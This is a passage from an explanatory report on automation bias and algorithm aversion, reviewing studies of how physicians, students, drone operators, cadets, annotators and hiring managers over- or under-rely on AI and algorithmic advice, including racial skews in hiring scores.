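The adjusted gaps are larger than the raw gaps between the reported averages. This can happen if, for example, the treatment group happened to include stronger physicians, whose ability hid part of the effect. Such an imbalance would not be surprising with only 22 people in each group. Both raw gaps fall within the intervals around the adjusted ones, so the direction of the result does not depend on the adjustment, but the raw gaps give a more cautious estimate of its size.

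The errors affected only half of the vignettes, so the averages understate the effect of the wrong advice. If the treatment group did as well as the control group on the three vignettes with unmodified advice, the whole gap would come from the other three, where the raw difference would be about 23 points in the reasoning score and 29 points in top-diagnosis accuracy. If all six vignettes were also equally hard, physicians with wrong recommendations still gave the correct top diagnosis about 62% of the time. Many were misled, but most either did not rely on the recommendation or noticed that it was wrong.

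Wrong computer advice still misled physicians in the trial, all of whom had received 20 hours of training. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

The study also had no group working without ChatGPT, so its result combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the physicians would have scored 73% alone, a system that was wrong in half the vignettes left their average unchanged, because its good advice made up for the bad. If they would have scored 80% alone, it lowered their average by about 7 points. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot needs to know which of these is closer to the truth. It also needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong in practice, since the researchers chose the 50% error rate in the study.

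In a commentary on the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They argue that the result shows the known effect of wrong information from any source. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident suggestion may also mislead a physician.

To decide between these interpretations, a study must give other physicians the same wrong recommendations, word for word, and lead them to believe the advice comes from a person. Further groups should receive correct recommendations from each source, because physicians might give more weight to all of a colleague's advice, right or wrong. Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points when physicians think it comes from ChatGPT. If it also lowers them by 14 points when they think it comes from a colleague, attributing it to a machine has no additional effect. If the colleague's wrong advice lowers scores by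 only 5 points, the other 9 are due to something about the machine. If it lowers them by 20, physicians are more careful with the machine than with each other.

The objection is strong against the claim that physicians defer to AI systems in particular, but less so against the claim that they use a system's output in place of their own checking, which is all that automation bias requires. The trial's reported scores do not establish this second claim either, because they rate the answers and not how the physicians reached them. A physician who consulted other resources, weighed the evidence and still agreed with a plausible wrong diagnosis would get the same score as one who copied it. A record of what each physician read before answering, like the AutoCAMS logs, would distinguish the two.

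The wording of a recommendation may also affect how much clinicians rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that generative models make automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured text can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly. A study could test it by giving one group a wrong diagnosis in fluent paragraphs and another group the same diagnosis as a bare label.

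## When people reject good advice from a machine

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

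Rejecting good advice can also cause more errors in routine work than accepting bad advice. In the example of the 100 insurance claims, the reviewer gives up 18 correct decisions if she ignores the aid and 8 if she always follows it. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, the figures would be about 20 and 1, so the better the aid, the more correct decisions she gives up by ignoring it.

Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to the rejection of good advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that both an international declaration on military AI and a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons call for measures against automation bias. They link this emphasis partly to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

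### Abandoning a better forecaster

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which in some versions were their own. The forecasts were of things like how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

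Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Participants made an estimate, received a number as advice, and then revised their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

| | Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey | Logg, Minson and Moore |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew of the algorithm's record | Some had seen it make errors | They had seen no errors |
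| What they decided | Whether to use the algorithm or a person | How far to move towards the advice |
| The human alternative | Their own forecasts or another person's | Other people's advice |

Each difference could help to explain the opposite results. Seeing errors gives people a reason to doubt the algorithm. An all-or-nothing choice magnifies small preferences, because someone who thinks she is slightly better than the model has to reject it completely, but if she could combine the two estimates, she could move almost halfway towards the model's. People may also prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's but still prefer their own to both. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and when the participants were professional forecasters.

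The AutoCAMS students who saw the aid fail also trusted it less, but they responded by checking its diagnoses more thoroughly. A forecast about a student's future can't be checked yet, so people who doubt it can only discount or reject it. This may be why seeing an aid fail led to better use of it in one setting and neglect of it in the other.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reviews later work on what makes people accept or reject an algorithm's advice. People are more averse to this advice in tasks they regard as subjective, and less averse when they can make small adjustments to it. Experts often rely less on an algorithm's advice than on advice from non-experts.

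### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

Fu and Hanaki also ran their own experiment at Osaka University. They gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an older AI model, GPT-2, and some by both. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw one piece of advice, and estimated again. The advice came from ChatGPT for 45 students and from another student in the same group for 42. Students earned more money for more accurate answers.

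The students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59 and their peers' advice 0.33, although the two sources were about equally accurate. ChatGPT missed the true percentage by an average of 27.9 points and the peers by 28.1. The students' own first answers were off by about 29 points.

The rule for combining two independent estimates gives a best weight of about 0.53 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.51 for a peer's. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that typical errors are proportional to average ones. The students' actual weights were 0.59 and 0.33, which suggests that they relied slightly too much on ChatGPT and far too little on each other. Most of the gap between their weights came from neglect of human advice rather than automation bias.

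Because they gave the advice more weight, students advised by ChatGPT improved more than students advised by peers when the advice was good, but were less likely to improve when it was poor. In both groups, students were more likely to change their first answer when the advice was far from it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added advice from academic linguists.

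| Source of advice, 2025 sessions | Average weight of advice | Average error of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic experts | 0.55 | 30.8 points |
| ChatGPT | 0.51 | 27.8 points |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 0.32 | 28.4 points |

The students gave the most weight to the least accurate source. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, so Fu and Hanaki do not treat the linguists' errors as a fair measure of their skill. The students did not know this and seem to have relied on the experts' title. ChatGPT also received less weight than in the first experiment, which Fu and Hanaki attribute to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text.

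This task may favour ChatGPT, since people could reasonably expect one language model to recognise another's work. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study of numerical estimates in which people did not systematically rely more on AI than on peers.

### False alarms and misses

An alerting aid can err by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and acting on the aid's silence "reliance", a term this report uses more broadly elsewhere. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying because it is silent is reliance.

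Suppose an aid monitors 100 drone flights, 20 of which are heading for a collision. Two versions of the aid could each be right on 90 flights but call for opposite responses from the operator. The first misses 10 of the 20 collisions and never raises a false alarm. The operator should act on every alert but keep watching when the aid is silent, because 10 of the 90 flights without an alert are heading for a collision. The second catches all 20 but also sounds on 10 safe flights. She can rely on its silence but should check its alerts, because a third of the 30 are false.

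Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tried to separate these two effects by studying people who searched for targets while flying a simulated drone. Later researchers suggested that the difference might depend on how noticeable each kind of error was, because a false alarm attracts attention and a miss can go unnoticed.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond differently to misses and false alarms when both are equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. They complied more with alerts from an aid prone to misses than from one prone to false alarms. When an aid gave no alert, they relied on it more if it was prone to false alarms. The difference therefore does not depend on one kind of error being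 easier to notice.

Both kinds of error lowered participants' trust by similar amounts, so a trust questionnaire would not show which behaviour had changed. Yamani, one of the researchers, reports that lower trust accounted statistically for part of the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance. He also calls the error rates of about 30% in these experiments unrealistically high. People probably learn the pattern of an aid's errors quickly at that rate, but may not with an aid that errs once a month.

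Disuse can also spread from a bad aid to a good one. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. The same might happen at a company that installs one poor alerting tool beside several good ones.

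### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues compared how often people accept wrong advice with how often they reject right advice. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants gave a first answer under time pressure, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

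The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

| Share of these rounds | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI system's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Recorded as rejecting its right answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages are out of all rounds with advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a statistical model of only the wrong-advice rounds, the chance of following the AI system was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

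Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both samples rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the figures in the second row are probably much too high. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. Someone who agreed with correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected it.

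A rough correction assumes that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the public was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. The public would then have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about four times in five. The cadets would have done so between a quarter and a half of the time, depending on how the rounds divided between right and wrong advice. The public would have given up a right answer for the AI system's wrong one about 35% of the time, and the cadets about 11%. Rejecting correct advice is still the more common error in both samples, but the cadets no longer look as prone to it as the public.

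In both samples, people changed their answers about as often for the AI system as for the human analyst, so the study also does not show aversion to algorithms in particular. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested, while the public switched about as often in both cases. This may be because West Point teaches cadets about AI, but the cadets were also volunteers, were much better at the task, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers controlled for practice accuracy, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

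### When rejecting a suggestion takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

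Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation of automation bias predicts. But they also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless corrections as well as useful ones.

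Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, though Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes, a week earlier, for only 1,230 of the participants. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but this did little harm to their accuracy because more than half of the figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every figure. If the system had been right 95% of the time, rejecting more figures could easily have made sceptics the less accurate group.

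Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to annotators' later answers. This seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS result and with Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, but in those studies people could tell that the system had failed. Here, annotators had to notice the errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either.

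Whether people accepted a figure depended heavily on what they could recognise. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of figures that broke one of the reporting rules. In one table, the AI system's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The rest probably rejected it because they lacked this knowledge, not because they disliked the machine, and would probably have rejected the same figure from a person.

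### Conditions that predict each failure

One person can show both failures, as when a civil servant follows an aid mainly when it agrees with what she already believes. The experiments link over-reliance to these conditions:

- **Rejecting advice takes extra work.** Annotators who had to enter a replacement value accepted more wrong figures.
- **The user has a favourable view of AI.** These annotators missed more errors than sceptics did.
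- **The error is hard to recognise.** Annotators missed most of the figures that broke a reporting rule.
- **The user is less skilled or less trained.** Members of the public followed wrong AI advice about twice as often as the cadets.

They link under-reliance to a different set:

- **The aid raises many false alarms.** Drone operators complied less with its alerts. Misses had the other effect, making operators less willing to rely on its silence.
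- **People have seen the aid err and cannot check its next answer.** Participants abandoned a forecasting model that outperformed people.
- **Another aid nearby is unreliable.** Drone operators made less use of a drone that never failed.
- **The source has no apparent authority.** Osaka students gave their peers' advice about three-fifths of the weight they gave ChatGPT's, although it was nearly as accurate.
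- **Right advice looks wrong to a non-specialist.** Four in five annotators rejected the correct electricity figure.

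## Hiring and performance scores taken as impartial

A pilot follows an automated warning because he thinks it is accurate. A manager who follows a hiring score may think it is both accurate and fairer than her own judgment. This gives her an extra reason not to check the score, because her own reading of an application seems to her more likely to introduce prejudice than to catch a mistake.

A score is impartial in its procedure if it applies the same formula to everyone, and impartial in its outcomes if equally able groups do equally well. Computed scores are nearly always impartial in procedure but may not be in outcomes. For example, a formula might deduct points for a long commute. If few Black families live near the company's offices, Black applicants will lose more points on average for something that has little to do with how well they would work.

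### What people believe about computed judgements

In experiments published in 2021, Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that led to gender or racial disparities if an algorithm had made it than if a person had. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply their rules blindly. Members of groups that often face discrimination reacted the same way.

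Bigman and colleagues similarly found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by gender in hiring than when a person did, because they did not think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. The participants were right about the motive, but discrimination doesn't require one, and an applicant who loses a job because of a skewed score is no better off than one rejected by a prejudiced manager.

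Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) seem to have found the opposite. In four laboratory experiments and a large randomised experiment inside an organisation, participants thought a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same decision. Participants suspected the algorithm left out context and qualities that are hard to count, and so relied on less accurate information.

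These results are compatible, because someone can believe that an algorithm is free of personal grudges and also that it misses most of what matters about her work. The situations also differed, since Newman and colleagues asked how employees feel about being evaluated, while the other two teams asked how people react to a discriminatory outcome. None of these experiments shows how a manager uses a score to make a decision.

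### How a skew can hide in a hiring score

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined the recommendations of one vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in its database, based on how they played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

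The pymetrics games did not ask about race, and the company tried to remove disparities from its models. However, the score measures how much an applicant plays like employees the employer chose as examples. It therefore partly reflects the employer's own past choices, even if a manager treats it as an outside opinion.

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny. The rule flags a procedure that selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, if the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so pymetrics passes.

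Separate calculations for each position gave a different result. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% fell below the standard for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications.

The pooled figures can hide this because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, illustrates this with hypothetical warehouse and finance jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants.

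| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

A manager hiring for the finance job could see no disparity in an accurate audit of the vendor and conclude that her own scores are fair.

The summary reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with a disparity, but that is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. It also overstates the findings by claiming that the tools increase racial bias. The researchers found disparities in the recommendations, but they had no record of how people would have screened the same applicants, so they did not establish that the managers would have done better alone. They also had no measure of the applicants' ability, and only about 40% of the applicants reported their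 race.

Bommasani and colleagues do not know how managers used the recommendations. They treat "do not recommend" as almost equivalent to rejection because the average position received 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all. If they are right, the most important reliance on the scores happens before any manager considers a case, when the employer decides that managers will read only the recommended applications. Managers then cannot check the other applicants' scores against their files.

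### Reviewers who see a skewed recommendation

In other companies, a reviewer sees the recommendation and the application together. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, with average pay above $110,000, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher, with average pay of about $30,000 to $35,000.

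Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and the researchers indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. They wrote the work histories with ChatGPT and used ratings from 40 other people to select four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate had experience in a different occupation. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one racial group and one from the other.

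Each participant made four selections, the first without advice. In the others, a simulated AI system recommended candidates evenly across races, with a moderate preference for one race, or from one race only. The researchers based the moderate preference on a test of three real language models, which favoured White candidates when ranking the résumés. For some participants, the researchers reversed this preference. They included the complete preference to see how far people would follow the system.

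The table shows how often the simulated system favoured the White candidates, and how often participants chose two White candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate preference for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
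| Moderate preference against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no advice or advice that favored neither group. When the system moderately favored one group, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. When it always favored one group, they resisted a little, but they still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

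The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. A reviewer with four minutes and no way to rank them could reasonably follow the recommendation. The experiment therefore does not show that reviewers would pass over a clearly better candidate. But near-ties are common when many people apply, and a company that breaks them all with skewed recommendations will end up with a skewed workforce, even if it can defend each hire.

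Nobody in the experiment received the same recommendations from a person, so the result does not show special deference to AI.

Participants who rated the system's recommendations as poor still largely followed them. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they chose without advice.

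Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant behaved less consistently. When the system's complete preference matched the stereotype that White people hold high-status jobs and others hold low-status ones, their choices shifted by only about 4 points on average. When it contradicted the stereotype, they shifted by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so other researchers would need to confirm it.

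#### The test before the task

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before seeing the résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person pairs racial groups with ideas such as high or low status, and some employers use it in unconscious bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

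This is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased aid. The order of the tasks had a significant effect only in combination with the status of the job, and no comparison between two conditions was significant. The researchers also report no significant evidence that the order changed the effect of the recommendations. Taking the test first may have led people to choose fewer stereotypical candidates in general without making them more critical of the system. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from the reminder about stereotypes rather than from learning about their own associations.

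#### Online participants and real recruiters

The participants were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes and would never work with the people they chose. Many had some hiring experience, but few were professional recruiters. A recruiter who has to defend her choices to a department head may read applications more carefully, though she may also have hundreds of them and less than a minute for each. In the exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not change how people responded to the recommendations, but most of these online participants had only modest experience.

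The researchers also discarded about a third of the 2,300 selections. They dropped 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations they had shown the first participants. The people who chose the unqualified candidate were probably the least attentive, so the remaining results describe reviewers who had at least read enough to spot an obvious mismatch.

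### Following a score when it fits a stereotype

Wilson's participants could follow the system without contradicting anything in the résumés. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, instead gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

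Participants followed the algorithm no more often than they followed the expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. Their design includes the comparison that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wanted in the trial with physicians, but that comparison would not show whether people follow both sources too readily.

A second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, in which people follow an aid mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. Again, it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

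Selective adherence can lead to unequal decisions even when the score treats groups equally. Suppose a school system's aid wrongly predicts low performance for 10 minority teachers and 10 majority teachers. A supervisor looks into the predictions that surprise her and catches 6 of the errors about majority teachers, but only 2 of the errors about minority teachers. As a result, 8 minority teachers and 4 majority teachers receive undeserved poor ratings. An auditor who examined only the aid would find that it treated both groups equally, and the supervisor could point out that she followed the score in each of the 8 cases.

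Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this study shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no earlier results from civil servants for comparison, and professional training could also explain the difference.

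In Wilson's experiment, participants who dismissed the recommendations as unimportant changed their choices mainly when the advice contradicted a stereotype, the opposite of selective adherence. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Choosing among two White candidates and two who are not White draws attention to race, and people who notice it may try not to appear prejudiced. Judging a prediction about one teacher involves no such comparison, so a stereotype can affect whether participants believe the prediction without their noticing.

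### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Neither experiment tracked the people participants chose, so they can't show whether a manager does better by following a score or overriding it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used data from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

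Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed in the job about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

Managers often hired lower-rated applicants while higher-rated ones went unhired. Applicants are rated green, yellow or red, from highest to lowest. A manager makes an exception each time she hires a yellow applicant while a green one remains unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. Her exception rate is the number of exceptions she made divided by the largest number she could have made.

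Suppose a manager needs to hire 2 people from 5 green, 3 yellow and 2 red applicants. If she hires one green and one yellow, she passes over 4 greens for the yellow, which makes 4 exceptions. The most she could make is 16, by hiring both reds over the 8 better-rated applicants. Her exception rate is therefore 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

The average rate was 22%. A manager who ignored the ratings would have a rate of about 32%, by a rough calculation from the average mix of ratings and the average hiring rate. The managers therefore agreed with the test more often than they would have by chance, but they were far from always following it.

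Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should instead have had better hires. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimates imply that it lengthened jobs by about 45% at a location one standard deviation below the average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one that was one standard deviation above it.

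The most serious difficulty is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly record several exceptions. However, the result held when they considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager is less likely to run out of greens.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager initially passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this estimate is imprecise. The evidence was clearer for applicants passed over for a red, with yellows staying about 12% longer than the red and greens about 14% longer. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter service in exchange for better work, since the available data on output per hour showed no sign that managers who made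 more exceptions hired more productive people.

Hoffman and colleagues' findings are evidence from a workplace, not a laboratory, that managers can rely too little on scores, with measurably worse results. The findings also suggest that managers do not generally accept a score as final. But the researchers did not assign exceptions at random, so managers who made many of them may have differed in other ways. The researchers also caution that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful when the work is complex or involves a team.

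The test predicted how long people stayed, but this does not show that it was fair. A test could increase how long employees stay on average and still disadvantage one racial group, and the researchers did not examine whether this one did. When they write that managers may be "biased", they mean any preference that does not serve the firm, such as favoring applicants who share the manager's interests.

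### Performance ratings

There is little direct evidence on supervisors who use AI performance ratings. The Dutch experiments come close because they concerned a teacher's performance, but the participants did not know the teacher. Newman, Fast and Harmon studied whether people consider algorithmic evaluations fair, not whether supervisors follow them.

Hiring studies are an imperfect substitute for studies of performance ratings, because a recruiter usually meets an applicant once or not at all, whereas a supervisor may have watched an employee work for a year. The supervisor therefore has better evidence for correcting a wrong rating, and more reason to trust that evidence. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, which found that in a high-skilled service profession, managers' discretion over performance ratings was valuable to the company.

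A supervisor who has to tell someone that his work is poor may find it easier to attribute the rating to the computer. If she rates 30 people who work remotely, she may also know little about their work beyond what the system records. Whether she defers to the score more than a recruiter does probably depends on how much of the work she sees.

Unlike a hiring score, a performance rating can also affect the work it is meant to measure. If a supervisor accepts an inaccurate low rating, the employee may get fewer interesting projects, do worse work as a result, and receive another low rating. The company could then take the second rating as confirmation of the first.

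### Which findings carry over from the cockpit

Hiring and performance management share only some of the features that made automation bias easy to recognise in experiments with pilots and plant operators.

| Condition | Cockpit or plant simulation | Hiring score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an accurate reading that is independent of the aid? | Yes, usually an instrument | Only a résumé and perhaps an interview | Sometimes, if the supervisor sees the work or can count the output |
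| Can an observer tell that the aid is wrong? | Yes, in each case | Partly, for outcomes such as job tenure | Partly, for countable output |
| How soon does feedback come? | Within seconds or minutes | After months, and hardly ever for rejected applicants | After months, and the rating may affect it |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The crew, who are also in danger on a real flight | The recruiter, the employer and the vendor, while the applicant bears the loss | The supervisor and the employer, while the employee bears the loss |

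#### An independent reading

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls it "weak" automation bias when the drivers at the no-entry sign never look, and "strong" when they look and turn anyway. The article describes the weak form, in which a user does not consult readily accessible evidence against the aid's advice, as plausibly negligent.

Both forms of automation bias assume that contrary evidence exists. A recruiter can find some in a résumé, for example when an applicant with a low score has ten years of experience in the same job. If she doesn't open the file, she makes something close to an omission error. But reading 2,404 applications at two minutes each would take her about 80 hours, so the evidence is hardly "readily accessible". Any negligence may be the employer's, for not giving her the time.

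A résumé also provides much weaker evidence than a cockpit gauge. In the 80-student flight study, anyone who looked at the gauges knew that the aid was wrong. A recruiter who disagrees with a score has only her own judgement to go on, and the managers in Hoffman's data often did worse when they relied on theirs. Cockpit studies of how often people miss contrary evidence, such as the one in which every pilot obeyed a false fire warning, therefore do not show how often recruiters accept a bad score.

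An applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can apply to another, whose decision could serve as an independent check. This works less well if both companies use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them. If each application had independently carried the average 42% chance of no recommendation, the figure would be about 3%. This benchmark is rough because positions differ in how selective they are, but the observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline. In 42 cases, employers used the same model, so an applicant to two companies sharing a model would receive the same score twice.

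They found no such excess in an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, whose decisions looked independent. That study measured employer callbacks and covered only entry-level jobs, so the two datasets are not fully comparable. Part of the excess may also reflect real differences between applicants, since someone unsuitable for one job may be unsuitable for several, and the researchers could not measure ability.

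#### A definable error

In AutoCAMS, the aid's diagnosis was either right or wrong. Whether a company should have hired someone is harder to establish, because it depends on what the company wants. Hoffman and colleagues could identify bad exceptions only because the firms cared about how long workers stayed and the workers all did the same simple task. In a job where performance is harder to measure, a manager could disagree with an applicant's score indefinitely without either the manager or the score being demonstrably wrong.

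A racial skew in scores can be defined as an error, but it cannot be seen in a single case. Suppose a score leads to recommendations for 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Using Bommasani and colleagues' statistical test, an auditor would need about 85 applicants from each group to find this gap statistically significant. A recruiter who reads 20 applications cannot detect it, however attentive she is, because any of the rejections could be justified.

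Reviewing individual decisions more carefully can catch a score that doesn't reflect someone's experience, but to find a skew between groups, a company has to count outcomes by group for each position. It can do so only if enough applicants report their group.

#### Feedback

Recruiters get less feedback on their mistakes than pilots, who find out very soon if they have shut down the wrong engine. A recruiter may learn after three months that a hire has left, but she almost never learns that a rejected applicant would have done well. Hoffman and colleagues could compare passed-over applicants with the people hired ahead of them only because some managers later hired the passed-over applicants.

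Employers see how the people they hire perform but not how those they reject would have performed, which can make a mediocre score look good. Suppose 100 people apply, 60 of whom could do the job well. Fifty score high enough to be recommended, including 40 of the able ones, and the company hires 5 of the 50. On average 4 of the 5 will do well, and the managers will be pleased with the system. They will not find out that 20 of the 50 rejected applicants could also have done the job well. Hiring at random would produce 3 good hires out of 5 on average, so a recruiter with only a few hires a year would struggle to tell the difference.

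The AutoCAMS students checked more closely after seeing the aid fail, but recruiters rarely see a score fail because they don't see how the rejected applicants who might prove it wrong would have performed. The recruiters in Hoffman's data also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they may not have noticed when a hire went badly. They are like the radiologist who never hears about the cancer she missed, except that a rejected applicant's success at another company will not appear in the first company's records at all.

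#### Who answers for the result

A flight crew has a strong motive to check an automated aid because a mistake endangers them too. In hiring, most of the loss from a mistake falls on the applicant, so a recruiter who counts only her own loss has little reason to check. If she also counted the applicant's lost salary, even a small chance of error might justify spending ten minutes reviewing the file.

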